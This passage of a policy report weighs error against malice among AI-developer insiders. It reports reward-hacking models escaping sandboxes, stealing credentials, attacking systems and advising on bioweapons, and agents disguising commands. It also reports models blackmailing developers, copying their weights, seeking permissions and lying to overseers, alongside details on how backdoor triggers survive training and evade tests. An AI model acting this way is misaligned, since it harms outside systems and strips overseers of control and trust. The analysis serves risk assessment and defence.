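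In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in a realistic version of the company's training went on to misbehave more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, safety training then removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using this technique to train Claude. The reduction fits the classroom result, since in both cases the same act led to less misbehaviour elsewhere when the training made it look legitimate.

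In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible proxy for a developer that had not worked hard to prevent cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its isolated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it tried to take over the grader. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

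Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what negligence could do to a frontier model. It probably overstates the effect of ordinary carelessness, because the researchers picked environments with known loopholes. But they warn that cheating is very hard to eliminate from large training runs, so even a careful developer will probably miss some.

### How small a cause is enough

Sabotage can work with much less bad data than an accident seems to need. Planting a backdoor took 250 documents among billions of words. Betley and colleagues report that in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. Later work found effects with much smaller shares of bad data, but only when the test questions resembled that data. Nobody has established how few loopholes are enough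 to make cheating spread.

A saboteur can also choose the examples that do the most damage, whereas an engineer who loads a flawed dataset by mistake trains on whatever mixture it contains. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 per cent of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced 20 per cent.

But a small dose matters mainly to someone who has to avoid notice. An engineer who isn't hiding anything can load the wrong file and add thousands of bad examples, or approve a faulty grader that affects a whole training run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, describes a harmless example. OpenAI built a grader to give its models a "nerdy" personality, and the grader unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures.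 OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The mistake passed from one model to the next, as the effects of tampered training data might.

### How precisely the harm is aimed

Backdoors can be very precise. The most effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, so the fault would appear mainly on machines that used such paths. In a standard test of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. On tasks that matched the attack but lacked the trigger, they produced it at most 0.06 per cent of the time.

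Emergent misalignment is much less precise. A model trained on insecure code gives bad answers to anyone who asks, though Betley and colleagues found that it usually still refuses explicit requests for harmful help. Such a model might hurt many people a little, so it fits poorly with a threshold that applies to a single incident. It would be more dangerous if it ran a hospital's systems or a power grid, but nobody has tested that.

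Models that learned to cheat fall between these extremes. Qi and colleagues' model chose targets and pursued them through long sequences of harmful actions, but only where it could earn a reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research, and the model behaved well where there was no clear grader. Like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could pick a target and persist without a malicious person behind it. But it attacked whatever kept it from a high score, whereas a saboteur can attack where the damage would be greatest.

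### What ordinary tests find

Capability benchmarks would not have exposed the planted faults. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on such tests, and the clean one scored 58.3. Accidental faults look easier to find, because eight simple questions exposed the model trained on insecure code. But that model was fine-tuned only on bad examples, and real training data is mixed.

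Dubiński and colleagues tested more realistic mixtures. They asked the models the usual questions and then asked them again with a cue from the bad data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of code:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
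| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | Up to 8.7% on a single question |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

In the recipe experiment, the model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but sometimes gave harmful answers when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody had designed the fishing trip as a trigger. So an accident can create something much like a backdoor, and the developer may not know it exists.

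Planted faults can still be harder to find than accidental ones. The accidental cues came from the training data, which the developer owns and can search, whereas a saboteur can choose an obscure trigger and delete the evidence. By the rule of three, a developer would need to check about 3,000 ordinary answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 0.1 per cent of them, but even an unlimited number of ordinary questions would not reveal a fault if none of them set off its trigger.

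A model that has learned to cheat can also pass tests. Qi and colleagues write that it is very hard to tell from normal evaluations that their model is misaligned, even though it joined in every simulated version of the recent break-ins.

### Whether further training removes the fault

The evidence is mixed on whether further training weakens planted triggers. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this effect. But the most effective backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent barely changed during post-training, with success rates of 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 per cent after the first, second and third stages.

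Emergent misalignment seems easier to remove. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training a misaligned model on correct code realigned it. In their first tests, Rao and colleagues needed only about 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar. In Dubiński and colleagues' test, 10,000 harmless examples removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue. The remaining 0.41 per cent is a small risk in one conversation, but it adds up over a popular model's many conversations.

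The cheating study is less reassuring, because safety training fixed chat behaviour but left much of the misbehaviour in agents, which are the models most able to cause damage. A developer who tested only chat behaviour would have concluded that the training had worked.

### From the laboratory to an insider's mistake

These experiments can't show how often staff would cause either kind of fault, because the researchers introduced the fault every time, but they do provide some information about severity. Training that rewards cheating is almost certainly the most common of the faults described here, since OpenAI found it in its own models' training after the Hugging Face incident. We have no comparable evidence for estimating how often backdoors are planted.

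The experiments also compare kinds of fault, not kinds of insider. A file of insecure code produces the same model whether an engineer loads it by mistake or on purpose. A saboteur could also leave loopholes in 80 training environments, so a malicious insider can cause every fault that a negligent one can, and can plant targeted triggers as well. The worst sabotage of a model must therefore be at least as bad as the worst mistake, but the experiments don't show how much worse.

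No study both planted a trigger and let cheating spread in the same model. Researchers built backdoors into pretraining only in models of at most 13 billion parameters, while the most alarming result on cheating comes from a frontier-size model. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they lacked the resources to test this. Their backdoor produced one fixed command. It is still unknown whether subtler behaviour, such as flaws tailored to each program or secret loyalty to one person, could be planted as durably.

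It is also unclear how far the effects would extend outside the laboratory. The harms the experiments measured were gibberish, commands that agents produced in tests, answers scored by another AI model, and attacks on simulated systems. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

Anthropic investigated four real break-ins by Claude models during security tests and found that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It couldn't trace the behaviour to a single cause in training.

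## Expert threat assessments for frontier AI developers

Laboratory experiments show what a planted or accidental fault can do to a model, but not how likely anyone at a developer is to cause one. Defence planners have to judge that likelihood anyway, and RAND, an American research organisation, has twice asked panels of specialists to do so, first about the theft of model weights and then about the theft of research ideas. The specialists rated how feasible each kind of attack was but not how much harm it would do, so their answers support only part of an argument about catastrophe.

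### How RAND consulted its experts

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two were insider-threat specialists. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. Insiders and criminal gangs are both in the third of the five classes, because a developer must invest roughly the same amount to stop either.

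RAND then described five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. Protection against insiders starts at level 3. Level 2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, and RAND warns that insiders are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". The experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they disagreed widely about how feasible it was to recruit or coerce staff.

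RAND also notes that "a large portion of insider risk results from nonmalicious insiders", though it gives no figure. It puts their mistakes under headings such as exposed passwords and wrongly configured storage, and puts bribery and extortion under "human intelligence", so that category covers only deliberate insiders.

The second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), looked at the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three specialised in human intelligence, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The team listed 44 kinds of attack, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. The new ones include hidden recording devices, former employees and "elicitation", in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards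 a secret.

Each of the 20 experts judged whether an attack was feasible on a two-point scale, and the team converted the combined answers to a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that the experts agreed an attack could work. If they all thought an amateur might just manage to bribe a researcher, that attack would presumably score as high as one they all thought almost certain to succeed.

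### Recruited spies and careless talk

The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, and workshop participants consistently made them the highest priority, which seems to support the view that malicious insiders are the main danger. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that employees who let secrets slip in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events are a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. This seems to support the view that negligent insiders are the main danger.

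The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a human intelligence threat does not always involve a malicious insider. Of the seven methods the study lists, bribing an employee and planting a trained candidate usually create a malicious insider. Elicitation works on loyal employees who don't realize anything is wrong. Extortion, seduction and approaches to former employees can produce either a knowing or an unwitting accomplice, and pressure on the company itself may not involve a disloyal employee. Much of what the experts feared therefore combines a malicious outsider with a careless insider.

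Carelessness also helps the weakest attackers. Experts thought several attacks were feasible even for an amateur, including using exposed passwords, finding misconfigured systems and tricking staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks mainly to human and process failures by the defender.

The finding about careless talk doesn't carry over well to model weights. A researcher can explain a valuable idea in a half-hour call, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and can't be leaked in conversation. Copying two terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. Someone who steals an idea also needs computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a thief with the weights can run the model at once. So the clearest expert evidence about careless staff concerns an asset that is several steps away from a catastrophe.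 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some ideas may be worth more strategically than any single model, because they improve one generation after another, but they did not try to estimate the impact of a theft.

### The case that deliberate acts dominate the extreme

People who rank malicious insiders as the greater threat usually argue, as in the first section's example of the contractor's sale, that a spy delivers a dangerous model to somebody who wants to use it, while an engineer's mistake leads to misuse only if it coincides with somebody else's plans.

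RAND's account of recruitment suggests that such spies are easier to find than the word "traitor" implies. A recruiter can hide their link to a foreign state and tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the files will help slow it down, or tell one who thinks the company is too secretive that the files will expose it. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, explain afterwards that it was a crime, and threaten to report it. Some states use agents they trained long before choosing a target. Vetting is weak against all of these methods because, when hired, the employee may have no bad intentions or may have very good cover.

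Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, public records undercount malicious attacks most when the attacker is a well-resourced state. But outsiders can't check this, and people who have spent their careers working on espionage may be quicker to see spies.

The more basic objection is that a state may want the weights without wanting a catastrophe. A government that steals a model probably wants military, commercial or intelligence advantages, and an attack that killed thousands of people would invite retaliation. A terrorist group might want such an attack, but would find it much harder than a state to place or recruit someone with access to weights. The danger is greatest if the stolen copy spreads beyond the state that took it, which could happen through that state's own careless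 staff.

Another version of the argument involves no theft. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. People who take or hold power by force have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and some of those people may refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that obstacle. Forethought describes three ways it could happen:

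- A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into models, which pass their tests and act on those loyalties after armies or ministries have adopted them.
- A few senior people keep the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can take the rest.

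The insiders in these scenarios are company leaders and senior officials, who set the rules for everyone else. Background checks on new engineers would not stop them. SB 53's threshold also fits these scenarios badly, because a coup could be nearly bloodless and still be worse than most disasters that meet it.

Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than people at a wide range of work, on governments giving it a great deal of control, and on plotters being able to hide their plans from colleagues, rival companies and auditors. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would also have to trust their AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. An AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. That outcome, which the plotter never wanted, would result from both malice towards the country and negligence about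 the AI.

### The case for error

Experts who rank error above malice as a risk point to how many chances staff have to make a mistake. Few people at a developer would ever consider selling its weights, but many decide every week how to test a model, which tools to connect it to, and whether an odd result matters.

Staff could accidentally cause a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous model, running it without the right protections or failing to contain it. Release is the hardest of these errors to undo. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. If tests had missed a dangerous ability, everybody would have access to the model, including people who could never have recruited a spy to steal it. Tests do miss things, as Anthropic's pre-release checks did with the models that broke into real systems.

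OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for the other two. Staff ran models with several safeguards off, saw signs of trouble, and restarted the test.

One objection is that most mistakes would lead to disaster only if someone else exploited them, and people who would do that are rare. A company can also shut down a model on its own servers within minutes of noticing a problem, but it can't shut down a stolen copy.

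"Error" can also explain too much. Investigators can find an imperfect defence after any theft, so an analyst who counts every such flaw as negligence will find negligence in every case. Blaming error is informative only if it refers to a specific lapse, such as an alert that staff ignored or a rule that they skipped. The Hugging Face incident clearly meets that standard, but a theft by a trained agent who had proper authorisation and set off no alarms would not.

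### AI systems as insiders

Some specialists think the argument about careless and malicious people leaves out the AI systems themselves. Pistillo and colleagues count AI models with authorised access as insiders. They are writing about government agencies. The US military's generative AI platform has more than 1.3 million users, and some models run on classified networks. In tests, models have leaked information to outsiders, blackmailed their developers or users, sabotaged work, and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Some have also secretly sought extra permissions and lied to the people overseeing them.

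An AI insider can resemble a negligent employee as well as a malicious one, because models also make ordinary mistakes, such as accidental disclosures. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer add a third possibility, that a hostile state or criminal group subverts the model. They replace "person" with "entity" in their own definition of an insider, and expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones.

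Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour in artificial tests doesn't prove it will behave the same way in real use. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that limit the damage if both fail. Most existing programmes for catching insiders were written for human staff and may not cover models.

The conclusion that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. A developer can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations, read much of its reasoning and switch it off, but can't do any of this with an employee. Models are worse in other ways, because the prospect of prison doesn't deter them and every copy has the same flaws. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a company is very unlikely to hire 700 spies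 at once.

AI developers face a harder version of the problem than the agencies Pistillo and colleagues discuss, because their models help to write code and produce training data for later models. Models used inside a company may also expose secrets unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can show employees material they aren't authorised to see.

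### Five routes to catastrophe

How much error and malice matter depends on how the disaster happens. In the table below, "error" means a specific lapse by staff, and "malice" includes malice by outsiders. Neither term covers the AI system's own behaviour.

| Route | Could error alone suffice? | Could malice alone suffice? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights | No, because somebody must misuse the copy | Yes | Leaks of two models, neither with a known catastrophe |
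| Covert change to a model | Not for a targeted change, though accidents can cause broad faults | Yes, in principle | Experiments, mostly on small models |
| Misuse of an unguarded model | No | Yes | Filters off for about 50,000 people, with no clearly concerning misuse found |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Yes, if the system then does the harm | Yes, if somebody sets it loose | Real break-ins by AI agents, with limited damage |
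| A warning missed or suppressed | Only together with another route | Only together with another route | OpenAI's missed warnings in 2026 |

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights were on the public internet about a week later. In early 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said a customer's overenthusiastic employee had leaked one of its models. The leakers seem to have acted deliberately but without wanting to hurt anybody. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, though today's models could do much more damage.

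RAND's examples of wrong settings include a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, which is larger than a frontier model by RAND's estimate. If the files had included the weights of a dangerous model, the consequences would have depended on who found them. Staff error makes theft easier, but weights can also be stolen without it.

A covert change needs somebody to choose a target, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how that might work in a fictional account set in 2028. Chinese intelligence steals the logins of engineers at an AI company and studies the filters that keep bad text out of its training data. The spies then post code online that will pass those filters. The company's next coding agent writes subtle security flaws, but only into software that looks American, and nobody at the company notices for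 nine months. None of the company's staff is malicious. The engineers fall for phishing messages, which makes them compromised insiders, and the harm comes from their error combined with the spies' malice. A malicious engineer with access to the training data could have saved the spies most of the work.

Real attacks have been much cruder than the secret loyalties Forethought fears. Banerjee and Aarne report that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. That took one person and no inside access. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker. The next month, OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack and disguised some of their commands, which suggests that models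 are getting closer to having these abilities. However, the agents were trying to get a better test score, and no one had secretly trained them to pursue that goal.

The evidence on misuse of unguarded models is only slightly reassuring. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 50,000 people, and no clear misuse was found. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 1 in 17,000. A group that size could therefore include three people willing to misuse a model, and a single capable one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Many of the contractors in the group probably didn't know that the filters were off, whereas employees with official access to helpful-only models know that those models are unguarded. A careful attacker could also have asked questions that looked like ordinary work.

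Loss of control is the only route to catastrophe that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It also has the best evidence from real AI developers, because the Hugging Face incident had nearly all the parts of such a disaster except the scale. It is unclear whether agents that cheat on tests would ever do a thousand times more damage. But if agents with larger goals controlled a power grid or a laboratory, the same kind of mistake by staff could do far more harm. A malicious employee could also cause a loss of control, for instance by deliberately removing an agent's restrictions, but nobody is known to have done so.

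Missed warnings don't cause disasters by themselves, but they let other threats progress further, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Deliberate suppression is harder to document, and nobody has publicly shown that staff at an AI developer buried a warning about a model that later caused serious harm. The most likely motives would be protecting a launch date or, as with Jack Teixeira's supervisors, fear of an overreaction. A manager who hid a bad test result for either reason would count as negligent, while a spy who hid one to protect an operation would count as malicious.

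### How safety frameworks treat insiders

Frontier developers publish frameworks for protecting their models as the models become more dangerous. They revise these frameworks often, so descriptions of them can become outdated. RAND observed in 2024 that the frameworks often defined security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

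In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request more access, so they include the employees best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3, which is the first RAND level to include insiders.

Google DeepMind reached a similar position in a different way. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to RAND's level 2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. It recommended level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could replace whole teams of AI researchers. So DeepMind recommended more protection against its own staff for models that could advance AI than for models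 that could help somebody make a weapon.

The amateurs most likely to need an AI model's help with a weapon are also the least likely to have an agent inside a frontier developer. States are much better at recruiting agents but need less help. This is a reasonable argument that insiders pose less weapons risk, but it is weaker for an insider who shares the amateurs' aims or doesn't care who buys the model. RAND's experts considered insiders a major risk even in operations well below the state level.

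The rules for raising alarms that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident address mistakes, and would have helped with the warnings the company missed in May and June. A malicious employee could break them, but others would at least know who was responsible for each decision.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them decide how strong that security should be, so a company can comply while openly accepting some risk from its own staff.

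Several of the measures in RAND's level 3 would both obstruct a thief and catch many mistakes. Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Reducing the number of people with access would also help against both, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about it. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

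Stricter measures mostly target deliberate acts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several for the top two of their own five levels: planting false information to trace leaks, requiring holidays so that someone else can notice what an employee has been hiding, restricting foreign travel, and providing living quarters on site. They warn that measures at these levels would change how a research company works and might need government help. They place a protected way for staff to report concerns at the second level, where most measures cost little.

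These measures do little about the senior people in Forethought's scenarios, who could change the rules or order exceptions. RAND comes closest at level 4, where it recommends vetting investors and others with influence over the company, and giving the security team the authority to resist other interests. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has sole access.
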